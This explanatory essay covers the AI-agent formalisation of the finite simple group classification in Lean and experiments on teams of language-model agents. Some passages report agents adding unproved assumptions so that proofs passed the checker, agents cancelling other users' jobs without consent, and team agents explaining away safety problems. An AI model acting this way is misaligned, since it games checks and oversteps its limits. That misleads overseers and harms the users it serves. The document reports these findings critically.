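A group is a collection of transformations in which performing any two in succession gives another member, and each has an inverse that undoes it. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the example of the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Mathematicians can break any finite group down into simple groups, roughly as they can break a whole number into primes. They do this with normal subgroups, smaller groups inside the larger one that let them split it into two factors. A simple group's only normal subgroups are itself and the one containing only the transformation that changes nothing.

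The theorem lists every finite simple group. All but 26 belong to infinite families: the cyclic groups with a prime number of elements, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, and 16 families of "groups of Lie type". The 26 exceptions are called sporadic groups. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Much of the difficulty is in proving that the list is complete. Mathematicians do this by supposing that some finite simple group is not on the list and showing that no such group can exist.

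### Dividing the proof into cases

In 1954 Richard Brauer promoted a strategy of identifying simple groups from the centralisers of their involutions. An involution is an element that undoes itself, such as a half-turn of the cube. Its centraliser is the set of elements that commute with it, meaning that they give the same result whether applied before or after it. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in 255 pages, that every finite simple group outside the cyclic family has an even number of elements. Every group with an even number of elements contains an involution, so Brauer's strategy could apply to all the remaining groups.

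Daniel Gorenstein proposed a 16-step plan for completing the classification in 1972, according to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), an account of the Axiom project by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Much of the work consisted of separate theorems, each about possible groups with a particular internal structure. The Bender–Suzuki theorem, for example, covers groups with a "strongly embedded" subgroup. The work was modular, since someone working on one case could rely on the statement of a colleague's theorem without having read its proof.

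Dividing a proof this way risks leaving gaps. Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but nobody had finished the case of the "quasithin" groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a proof of 1,221 pages. Harada and Solomon later repaired another omitted case, according to *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an earlier project at Tsinghua University to put part of the classification into checkable form. Even if every paper on the other cases had been correct, the theorem would still have lacked a proof, and somebody had to know the whole plan well enough to notice.

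### Who knew how the parts fitted

*Local recognition of reflection graphs on Coxeter groups* (2008) quotes an estimate by Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon that the proof ran to between 10,000 and 15,000 journal pages by 1994. Mathematicians had written its parts at different times and for different purposes. They often left out steps that specialists would find obvious, and they didn't always use the same definitions. For instance, two books on the Feit–Thompson theorem define a "type I maximal subgroup" differently. One requires a condition to hold for every subgroup of a certain kind, and the other for at least one. The definitions are equivalent, but a reader needs a further theorem to see why.

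Specialists carry many such connections in their heads, and the names on later work suggest that only a few people knew how the whole proof fitted together. Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon published a 350-page overview, which Scientific American compared in 2015 to a student's crib. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) described a group of mathematicians, including Solomon, who were partway through writing a more coherent version of the entire proof. Solomon had also helped to repair the omitted case. When Axiom's staff ran into trouble in 2026, they asked Lyons and Solomon.

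The field had a kind of shared understanding, but much of it depended on people who had worked on the original proof. Aschbacher, quoted in 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), thinks nobody can write a very long and complicated argument without making mistakes. If he is right, a field with a 15,000-page proof will keep needing people who can judge whether a newly found mistake matters.

### What a proof checker does to integration

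Lean is a programming language in which people can write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a small program, called the kernel, to check every step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck": no researcher can personally verify every result they need, so they tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. Lean removes this bottleneck by letting them rely on the kernel instead.

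Someone who uses another person's lemma in Lean needs only its exact statement, because Lean checks both that the proof establishes the statement and that the later argument uses it properly. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) describes Lean's "sorry" marker as an instruction to count something as already proven. One person can therefore build on a lemma while another is still trying to prove it, as long as somebody removes every "sorry" before the end.

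Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof checker Lean, told the Simons Foundation that mathematicians love being able to work with people they have never met. He compared the mathematician to a programme manager who designs the project while others fill in the holes. Each contributor only has to write proofs that pass Lean's checks, whereas without a checker any two contributors whose work is connected may have to convince each other that their results are correct.

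This resembles Parnas's scheme for software, but with stricter interfaces. IBM's limits for each part of OS/360 left out disk access, whereas a Lean statement must include every condition its proof needs, or the proof fails. The statement can still be the wrong one for the job, and the contributors still have to agree on definitions and decide who proves what.

For people, the obstacle was the time it takes to write computer-checked proofs. Knies's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim* reported that a team led by Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research spent more than six years on one for the Feit–Thompson theorem. The theorem's original proof is about 1.7% of the classification's 15,000 pages, so at the same rate one such team would need about 350 years for the whole classification. That estimate is too pessimistic because Gonthier's team had to build basic libraries that later work could reuse.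 But in a discussion in the Lean community archive (2024), one user called it hopeless to try to get humans to formalize the classification. The user thought AI might manage it soon because the arguments need less advanced machinery than Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Twenty-four days in October

*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors to Axiom's project, eight of whom contributed mathematics. On 1 October the team began turning the literature and existing Lean libraries into a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. The first AI agents started claiming tasks the next day. Some broke theorems into parts, and others searched for known results, wrote proofs, reviewed statements or merged code. An agent that needed an unproved result could pass the job to another agent. Mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles,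 and engineers kept the system running.

At first the agents often proved the wrong thing. An agent would add an assumption that nobody had proved, then derive the result from it. Lean accepted the proof because it was a valid proof of the statement the agent had written. According to 机器之心, Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that rested on such assumptions. In an extreme example from Nie and colleagues' own project, an agent had put a theorem's conclusions among its assumptions. This made the proof trivial, and the mistake went unnoticed until another proof needed the theorem.

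Joining the pieces also took a lot of computing. A change to one basic theorem could force Lean to recheck everything that depended on it, and the checks fell behind the agents' output. Engineers responded by setting up a shared store of results that Lean had already checked and running more checks in parallel.

By 10 October the agents had proved that the Monster is simple. Three days later, dozens of agents wrote code all day and completed only one milestone. The remaining problems contained many smaller ones, and the agents could keep producing correct proofs without being able to tell how much of the original problem was left. Axiom's staff divided the problems further and required the agents to explain how the small proofs would combine to prove the required result.

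*Turing Agent* (2026) describes another system for writing Lean proofs, which enforces this requirement with a formal check. Before agents can work on the parts of a theorem, one of them has to prove in Lean that the parts, taken as assumptions, imply the whole. The system then hands out the parts, which several agents can prove at the same time. Unlike Brooks's programmers, the agents can test how the parts fit together before proving them, so a bad division of the work wastes much less effort.

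The finished proof has 43.1 million lines and 2.05 million declarations, which are definitions and theorems. About 1.2 million of those lines came from the Tsinghua project. Most of the errors the agents found in the literature were small, such as misprints or missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that somebody had to resolve.

One was in a lemma from Aschbacher and Smith's own work on quasithin groups. The lemma equated two quantities, and the agents found a group for which they weren't equal. Replacing the equality with an inequality made the lemma true, but a later argument had used the equality, so the team had to extend an earlier argument to cover the affected cases. This one-symbol mistake had consequences in several places, which nobody could have judged by reading the lemma alone.

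### The Unbalanced Group Theorem

The most serious problem was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which classifies the unbalanced finite groups. For any finite group G, let O(G) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements, and let C(t) be the centraliser of an involution t in G. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that G is unbalanced if O(C(t)) doesn't lie inside O(G) for at least one t. Mathematicians use the theorem to work out what a whole group must be from the centraliser of one involution.

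Walter had assumed that any simple groups produced by applying a certain operation to groups in a particular family would also belong to that family. The agents found a counterexample. The group PSL₂(49), which has 58,800 elements, leads to PSL₂(7), which has 168, and Walter's definition of the family excludes PSL₂(7). The theorem is still true, but this proof doesn't work.

Axiom could have borrowed from the newer version of the classification, but it would then have had to formalise many more results. Its staff consulted Lyons and Solomon instead, and a theory Solomon published in 1976 supplied the main idea for another route. The agents then completed the argument by proving a new theorem, "Preservation of simple tops". After the run, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter route that uses only methods from the original proof and doesn't need the new theorem.

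The error had been in print for almost 40 years. It was exposed within weeks because Lean requires every step of a proof, but the dozens of agents needed advice from two specialists who had worked on the classification in the 1970s to get past it. They may have needed this advice only because time was short, since the shorter route was available in the old literature. Even so, what the specialists remembered saved the agents a good deal of searching.

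### How far the work divides

Axiom hasn't measured how much faster its project went with dozens of agents than it would have gone with a few. Nie and colleagues measured this on a smaller scale. Their system, FormaTheoria, produced more than 994,000 lines of Lean in about seven months and reached the Bender–Suzuki theorem. For one theorem along the way, they compared agents working one at a time with up to ten working at once. Both runs began with correct Lean versions of all the definitions and theorem statements, so the comparison covers only writing proofs.

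Running up to ten agents in parallel cut the time from 51.4 hours to 12.3, a 4.2-fold speedup. The longest single job took 7.6 hours, so unless that job could be divided, adding agents could not have raised the speedup above about 6.8. Amdahl's law gives a similar limit of about 6.5 if ten agents were available throughout.

The parallel run also used 45.7% more tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Nearly all the extra tokens were ones the agents read. A separate test by Nie and colleagues suggests why. An agent took 17.3 hours to prove a series of theorems from one section of a book in a single session. With a fresh session for each theorem, the same work took 23.6 hours, because the agent had to learn the section's notation and background again each time, as Brooks's newcomers had to learn their project. A single long session avoids this repetition but can prove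 only one theorem at a time.

The structure of the finished proof also limits how far people or agents can divide it. Nie and colleagues traced the dependencies among the 30,298 declarations that the Bender–Suzuki theorem uses, excluding Lean's standard library. A declaration's depth is the length of the longest chain of results it depends on.

| Position among the declarations | Depth |
|---|---|
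| Median | 2 |
| 90th percentile | 38 |
| 95th percentile | 169 |
| 99th percentile | 378 |
| Bender–Suzuki theorem | 458 |

Most of the declarations depend on very little, so many agents can work on them at once. But the final theorem is at the end of a chain of 459 declarations. If every declaration took equally long and no agent could start one before the results it depends on were ready, an unlimited number of agents would finish at most 66 times as fast as one. Nineteen consecutive depths have only one declaration each, which suggests that extra agents would have had almost nothing to do there.

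This is only a rough limit, because some declarations take far longer than others and another proof might have a shorter chain. The "sorry" marker also lets agents prove later steps first if they know the exact statements of the earlier ones, but in practice they often don't. Nie and colleagues started their system with three books, and it had to find another twelve books and papers as it discovered what the proofs depended on.

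Some repairs stopped the parallel work. When two formalised results didn't fit together, one agent repaired them while all the others waited, so that none of them built on a statement that was about to change. The agents had to revise only 284 of the 10,417 declarations in the parts of the project that needed repairs, but 192 of these were in two sections of one book, the two that relied most heavily on results from other sections. As on OS/360, most of the problems arose where one group's work had to fit with another's. Nie and colleagues didn't record how long the pauses lasted.

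### Forty-three million lines that nobody reads

Someone who read one line of Axiom's proof every second, for 2,000 hours a year, would finish in six years. If the 31 contributors split the proof evenly, each would read about 1.4 million lines. To know that the theorem is true, people only need to check that the final statement and its definitions match what mathematicians mean by the classification, and the kernel checks the rest. Nie and colleagues did a similar check for the Feit–Thompson theorem by comparing their final theorem with an independently written version that used only terms from Lean's standard library.

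A reader who wants to know why the list of groups is complete gets much less help. Agents also write longer proofs than people. FormaTheoria's proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem takes 626,021 lines, about 15 times as many as the proof by Gonthier's team. Part of the difference comes from the languages and their libraries, but part may come from helper results that a person would have combined or removed.

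The classification is a favourable case because the agents followed a proof that people had already written. Mathematicians can still read the original papers alongside Axiom's list of corrections, and use its map of the proof to see which results a theorem depends on. A specialist who finds an error in an old paper can look up what relies on it, where before they might have had to ask Lyons or Solomon. This makes the proof easier to maintain, but it doesn't train anyone to replace Lyons and Solomon.

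Some mathematicians think that a proof without human readers has little value. Two days after Axiom's announcement, the Fields medallist Laurent Lafforgue told an audience in Shanghai that mathematical texts by AI lose their meaning unless mathematicians study and check them (金融界, *Axiom被曝24天将有限单群分类定理形式化，代码库超4000万行*, 2026). Lean can take over only the checking. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems alone. In November, a mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) had to choose between two proofs of another theorem, and preferred to read the thousand-page human one, which was under review, over something "inscrutable" from a commercial AI system.

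Others are more hopeful. Ingrid Daubechies, a former president of the International Mathematical Union, says that AI won't be the end of mathematicians. Some mathematicians have already learned from machine proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes recognising a construction from Sauer's own work in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, and calls the solutions "deeply creative". This is encouraging, but Sauer was unusually well placed to see the idea, and such a reader has to see a proof before anyone can explain it to the rest of the field.

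Several projects aim to make machine-written proofs easier to reuse. Hariharan (2026), in *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, separates verifying a proof from "canonising" it, which roughly means putting it into a standard form that others can build on. AI systems write everything in Tau Ceti, a Lean library, while people direct and review the plans. The goal is one coherent collection instead of many unconnected proofs.

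In November Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a library of some 16 million lines, with permanent tags that link every declaration to the text mathematicians already use. Readers who don't understand a piece of code can follow its tag to an explanation written for people. If an AI system were the first to prove a theorem, somebody would still have to write such an explanation.

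## Controlled tests of teams of AI agents

Axiom finished an enormous proof with dozens of agents, but nobody gave the same job to one agent to see how much the teamwork hurt performance. Other researchers have made that comparison on smaller tasks by running a language model both as a single agent and as several copies that have to work together. The team often does worse than one agent with the same amount of computing, which suggests that copies of a model don't escape coordination costs.

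### Why copies lose information

Copies of a model don't share working memory. Each agent's working memory is its context, a text that includes its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of everything it has tried. A single agent has all of this in one place, but agents in a team have to pass it on in messages or shared files, which usually leave out most of the detail. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this loss a "coordination tax" in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*.

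Suppose an agent traces a bug through 40 files and reports only that the fault is in the code that reads dates. The next agent doesn't know which files the first one ruled out, or why, so it must either search them again or assume they are fine. A longer report would help, but it would take time to read. People can explain a plan in a meeting much faster than they can carry it out, but for agents, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), passing on context takes about as much work as acting on it.

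The AI company's guide for developers, *Building multi-agent systems*, estimates that teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on an equivalent task. Teams use the extra tokens to give several agents the same background, send messages and summarise work for the next agent.

### Five ways to organise the same model

Kim and colleagues, who work at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model had the same tools and instructions however they organised it. They also fixed the total number of steps, so the members of a team had to share what a single agent could use alone. They compared five arrangements:

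- one agent working alone;
- independent agents, whose answers are joined at the end without any comparison;
- decentralised agents, which discuss the task with each other in rounds;
- centralised agents, which send their work to a coordinating agent that assigned it;
- a hybrid, with a coordinating agent and some direct messages between the others.

They ran these arrangements on six benchmarks, using all nine models on four of them and eight models on the other two, for a total of 260 configurations. The table shows the average results for three of the arrangements, as changes relative to one agent's success rate.

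| Benchmark | One agent's success rate | Change with independent agents | Change with centralised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (searching websites) | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52% | −15% | −3% |
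| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | +2% | −19% |

A coordinating agent raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8% and the best result. Independent agents cut success in PlanCraft from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0% and the worst result. The average change across all benchmarks and team types was −0.3%.

The financial tasks divide easily. One agent can read news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent built a stone wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, which could be looked up instantly, and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work. Because the token budget was fixed, messages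 between the agents took up tokens that a single agent could have used for planning.

The budget makes the comparison fair, but the comparison doesn't show what a developer could achieve by spending more. Kim and colleagues estimate that to match one agent's performance, teams needed from 1.6 times as many tokens (independent agents) to 6.2 times as many (hybrid teams).

### When one agent is already good enough

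Using a regression, Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than one agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks alone. A capable agent leaves fewer failures for a team to correct, but the team still has the overhead of exchanging messages. In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, they report that in 94% of validation configurations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help.

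The exact figure of 45% deserves little confidence. The threshold comes from dividing one regression coefficient in the preprint, 0.040, by another, 0.236. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data would also fit a much lower or higher threshold. There are also exceptions on both sides of the threshold. One agent solved only 32% of the BrowseComp-Plus tasks, yet independent agents did about a third worse. On Workbench, one agent solved 63%, and decentralised agents improved on that by 5.6%.

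The regression as a whole also fits weakly, explaining about 37% of the variation in success among configurations held back for testing (R² = 0.373). An earlier version had reached 0.513 on four benchmarks, before the researchers added the other two (Kim and Liu, 2026, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google's research blog). A much simpler regression, using only a model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little.

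The regression was better at ranking the arrangements, picking the best of the five in 87% of held-out configurations. But its data cover only one to four agents, so it is a poor guide to teams of a hundred. The journal version calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

### What a central check catches

A team with no central check can pass one agent's mistake into the final answer. Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralised agents and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of what the agents did. Failed tasks rose far less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, independent agents failed 63.0% of the time on average and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18.

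A coordinating agent can catch mistakes before combining the other agents' work, much as reviewers do at CMS, but the other agents then have to wait for it. The figures support having some check on the agents' work, but they don't show that a team without one makes 17 times as many mistakes in the work it delivers.

Single agents also did better in other comparisons. Tao Lin (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, tested six team systems and one agent on ten benchmarks, all with OpenAI's older GPT-4.1. Five of the six teams scored 2.56 to 11.29 percentage points lower than the single agent and cost more. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding agents did worse together than one did alone.

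### Having the facts and failing to combine them

One agent could have attempted all these tasks alone, but a team may be unavoidable when the material is too long for one agent's context. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) imitated this by dividing data among 2 to 100 agents, none of which could see the others' share. It used 30 tasks at three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, such as finding the largest number, each agent can send one result to a single agent for comparison. At the middle level, neighbouring agents need to exchange information. In the hardest, such as sorting a long list, any agent's numbers may belong anywhere in the answer, so every agent may need information from every other.

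Liu and colleagues measured coordination cost as the percentage by which a team's success rate fell below that of a single agent with all the data. If the single agent succeeds 80% of the time and the team 20%, the loss is 75%. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, teams of two lost 15 to 49%, and teams of fifty lost 80 to 100% on the two harder levels.

The agents often had the information they needed. On the easiest tasks, the best of the three models tested, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 88% on a measure that credits partly correct work, but its success rate was 62%. On the hardest tasks, no team of fifty or more succeeded. As teams grew, agents sent fewer messages per possible pair of agents, though larger teams had more information to combine.

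Two features of the test make large teams look worse. Each new agent brings its own share of the data, so a team of fifty faces a bigger problem than a team of two. Every agent must also submit the whole correct answer, which is much stricter than requiring shared understanding, where each member can rely on others for part of the explanation.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, looked more closely at where the information gets lost. They gave each of two copies half the facts for a problem that one copy could normally solve with all of them. The collaboration tax is the single agent's average score minus the pair's. They tested 11 models on 32 tasks and ran each task 50 times. From the conversations that failed, they identified four stages at which a pair can go wrong. If each agent had half of a maze, the failures could be:

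1. Grounding: an agent says that a passage is open, although neither half of the map shows it.
2. Querying: an agent doesn't ask about a passage that only its partner can see.
3. Integration: the pair chooses a route without first putting the two halves together.
4. Re-derivation: the partner accepts the route without retracing it.

Most failed conversations had problems at two or more stages. Whether the agents had integrated their facts was the best single predictor of how much they lost. Once the analysis included integration, whether they rechecked the answer added almost no predictive power, perhaps because a partner can't easily retrace a route that nobody has properly put together.

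The loss was smaller for more capable models, without exception. The weakest models lost about half of the success they had when working alone. Sun and colleagues then added an instruction for each of the four stages, which closed much of the gap. The agents could evidently do some of the missing work but didn't do it without being told to.

Anthropic found a similar problem in groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts shared by all four favoured the wrong option, so the group needed facts known to only one agent to choose correctly. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of the other models. Human groups often make the same mistake because they spend their discussion on what everyone already knows.

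### Brooks's law with agents

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) open *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* with Brooks's law, but they test something closer to Amdahl's law. They gave teams of one to five agents programming jobs with 20 parts and varied how many of the parts depended on each other. They assigned each part to an agent beforehand to keep coordination simple.

With five agents, Amdahl's formula allows a speedup of at most 3.6 if 90% of the work can run in parallel, 1.7 if half can, and 1.2 if only 20% can. As the formula predicts, the teams gained hardly anything on the most sequential jobs and gained most on jobs with mostly independent parts. Even on these, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the limit, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't fall significantly below it. When agents had to choose their own parts, the teams ran into conflicting changes, extra messages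 and delays from waiting for a slow agent.

Wu, Liang and Hu tested larger teams in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026). They had teams of 1 to 32 copies of the Chinese model Kimi K2 build eight web applications, including a shop and a library system. Tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose. For five of the applications, token use per agent was lowest with exactly eight agents.

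This is not evidence that eight is the best size for a team, because total tokens rose with every increase in team size. If one agent used 100,000 tokens and eight used 40,000 each, use per agent would fall by 60%, but total use would more than triple. Tokens per agent may fall at first simply because a larger team divides the tokens used for planning among more members. The comparison of team sizes also doesn't cover when the application was finished or how well it worked, and a test of Brooks's claim would have to measure both.

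Wu and colleagues also organised agents like Brooks's surgical team, with specialised roles, a coordinator and few direct links between the other agents. These teams produced work of competitive quality and used a similar number of tokens to existing ways of organising agents, but took longer. Sending most decisions through one coordinator probably explains some of the delay.

Neither experiment added agents to a project that was already late. New copies would have to learn the project, as Brooks's newcomers did. If the existing agents had left good records, the new copies could learn from them without interrupting anyone. Otherwise they would have to ask the other agents or work things out again.

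### Eighty agents and one game

Anthropic tested how much it matters whether agents depend on each other's work. In one test, which used a search that is easy to divide, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They could post on a shared forum and review each other's findings. Using the model Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Agents working separately, each told where to look, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens.

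About half of the flaws the team found were in parts of the code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both searched, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so each found some that the other missed. Coordination seems to have done little harm here, since an agent that overlooks a flaw doesn't disrupt the other agents' searches.

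The researchers then asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents submitted requests to merge their changes into a shared copy of the code. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of changes that the teams merged fell steeply as the teams grew. Teams of 80 agents opened 876 requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them.

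Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. This resembles modular work, but agents that rarely edit each other's files also do little to make the parts fit together. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents both edited shared files and merged most of their changes. Naming one agent chief executive, or telling the agents which teams to form, made little difference.

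All the games were bad: their interfaces were almost impossible to understand, and they ran at speeds that didn't suit people. The number of merged changes therefore measures how well the agents avoided interfering with each other's work, but it is a poor measure of whether they produced anything useful.

### Agents that work for different people

In all these tests the agents had a common goal. In practice, many agents will work for different people who share a budget, a calendar or a set of files. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator serving everybody with a team in which each person had their own agent, using 77 scenarios in four settings. The table gives results from three of those settings as a percentage of the best possible outcome, for teams whose agents could communicate.

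| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a limited token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Booking urgent clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, which included shared food orders and lodging, the coordinator met one user's specific request about twice as often as a team did.

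When agents shared a token budget, fewer of them took part as teams grew. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four acted at least once (an average of 2.6 agents), compared with 10% in teams of sixteen (1.6 agents). Adding a team leader improved the results at every size. A leader told to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator in teams of four and eight, but not in teams of sixteen.

Some agents interfered with others instead. GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max agents cancelled or shrank another user's job without agreement an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a run can have a high total score even when some users never agreed to the result.

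At the clinic, agents often had the information they needed but didn't use it. In scenarios that spread the facts about a patient's condition over several calls, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact for 57% of the patients Opus 5 failed to book in time. Clearer instructions, chiefly to book the patient that day instead of offering an alternative, raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95% and the Sonnet 5 team's to 92%. Both rates were higher than their coordinators', but only the teams received the new instructions.

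More communication didn't always help. Opus 5 agents that couldn't message each other succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 70% for those that could. Both groups could read the clinic's calendar and shared patient notes, which may have given them most of the information they needed. For group food orders, Paliskara and colleagues found that preventing an agent from placing an order until it had read its messages fixed more failed orders than running the task again.

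### When nobody takes responsibility

The agents that did nothing while sharing a budget resemble the students who pulled less hard in the rope experiments. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) separated agents' failures to share information from their failures to carry out the task.

In one study, ten copies of a model played a game in which each needed information from the others to complete its tasks. Sending information carried no penalty, and every agent was instructed to maximise the group's total. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the eight models, with 79%.

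Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for what it needed and complete the tasks. When a program made all the requests and o3 answered them, o3 reached only 15%. Its main problem was failing to send information. A small reward for sharing helped models with this problem, while explicit instructions roughly doubled the output of models that had trouble carrying out the tasks.

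Diffused responsibility also affects safety. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Erik Jones (2026) compared single agents with teams on two software projects and ten consulting proposals. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore or explain away a problem they noticed. Making one agent responsible for safety reliably corrected this behavior, as did having a coordinator publish the safety requirements, but group chats and mutual criticism did not.

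### The causes that copies and people share

AI copies and people both lose detail when they summarise their work, and both repeat work that a colleague has already done. Adding more of either can't speed up a job whose steps must happen in order. Brooks saw new teams start a software project over despite good documentation, and an agent that receives a short summary can have the same difficulty. These costs come from dividing information among several workers, whether they are people or AI.

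Other causes of coordination costs in human teams don't apply to copies of an AI agent. A developer doesn't have to train a copy for years or persuade it to move to another university. Copies don't leave before a paper is approved, and they don't need their names on it to get their next job. This removes much of what made the NSF projects and the CERN collaborations slow. But physicists also had a reason to earn each other's trust, because they would need colleagues in the future. Anthropic points out that agents enter a group with no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them.

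Copies of the same model tend to make the same choice, a problem that is much smaller in groups of people. In one Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In another, agents free to build anything impressive mostly chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects hit similar failures. When agents shared a system with limited capacity, they submitted 2.4 million job requests in one run, and the system accepted 117. Giving the agents different starting information or using several models should reduce the problem, though it would also give them less in common.

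If coordinating several agents takes too much work, developers can give the whole job to a single, more capable agent, as Kim and colleagues' threshold suggests they often should. Human groups don't have this option when a field is too large for one person to learn. None of these experiments tested whether people could understand what the agents produced, so a gain in the agents' efficiency could leave human readers further behind.

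### What newer models may have overtaken

The experiments cover several generations of models, and the newest were not always the best at working together.

| Experiment | Models | Agents in a team |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano; Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro; Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 | Up to 4 in the regression |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-Next-80B | 2 to 100 |
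| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-5-nano and three small GPT-4 models; Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4, Qwen3-8B | 2 |
| Mieczkowski and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 | 1 to 5 |
| Wu, Liang and Hu | Kimi K2 | 1 to 32 |
| Anthropic's game | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5, Opus 4.6 and 4.8, Mythos Preview | 10 to 80 |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, Qwen3.8-max | 4 to 52 |

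The sizes of the losses in Silo-Bench and *The Collaboration Tax* are probably out of date. Average success in Silo-Bench ranged from 8% to 37% among three models, and Sun and colleagues found smaller losses in every more capable model. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 ways that agent teams fail, but the list is probably out of date too, because it is based on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. In *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), teams of 3 to 20 agents completed at most 52% of their tasks in a fantasy game, but the four models tested included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini.

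Kim and colleagues' 45% threshold may matter more as models improve, since a single agent will exceed it on more tasks. But people will also give agents longer jobs, and Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that the benefits of working in parallel will then become too large to ignore. If developers train models to coordinate, results from models that were only told to coordinate will be a poor guide to how those models perform.

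General ability alone may not be enough for agents to work well together. Yadav and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's ability and its cooperation, and Jones found no clear trend in the safety gap. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on one of Jones's tasks and the smallest on another. Sonnet 5 shared code better than Anthropic's other models in the fantasy game, but when its copies had to share a token budget, they achieved less than half as much as one copy working for everyone.

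## Large runs of copied agents on a compiler and on Fermat's Last Theorem

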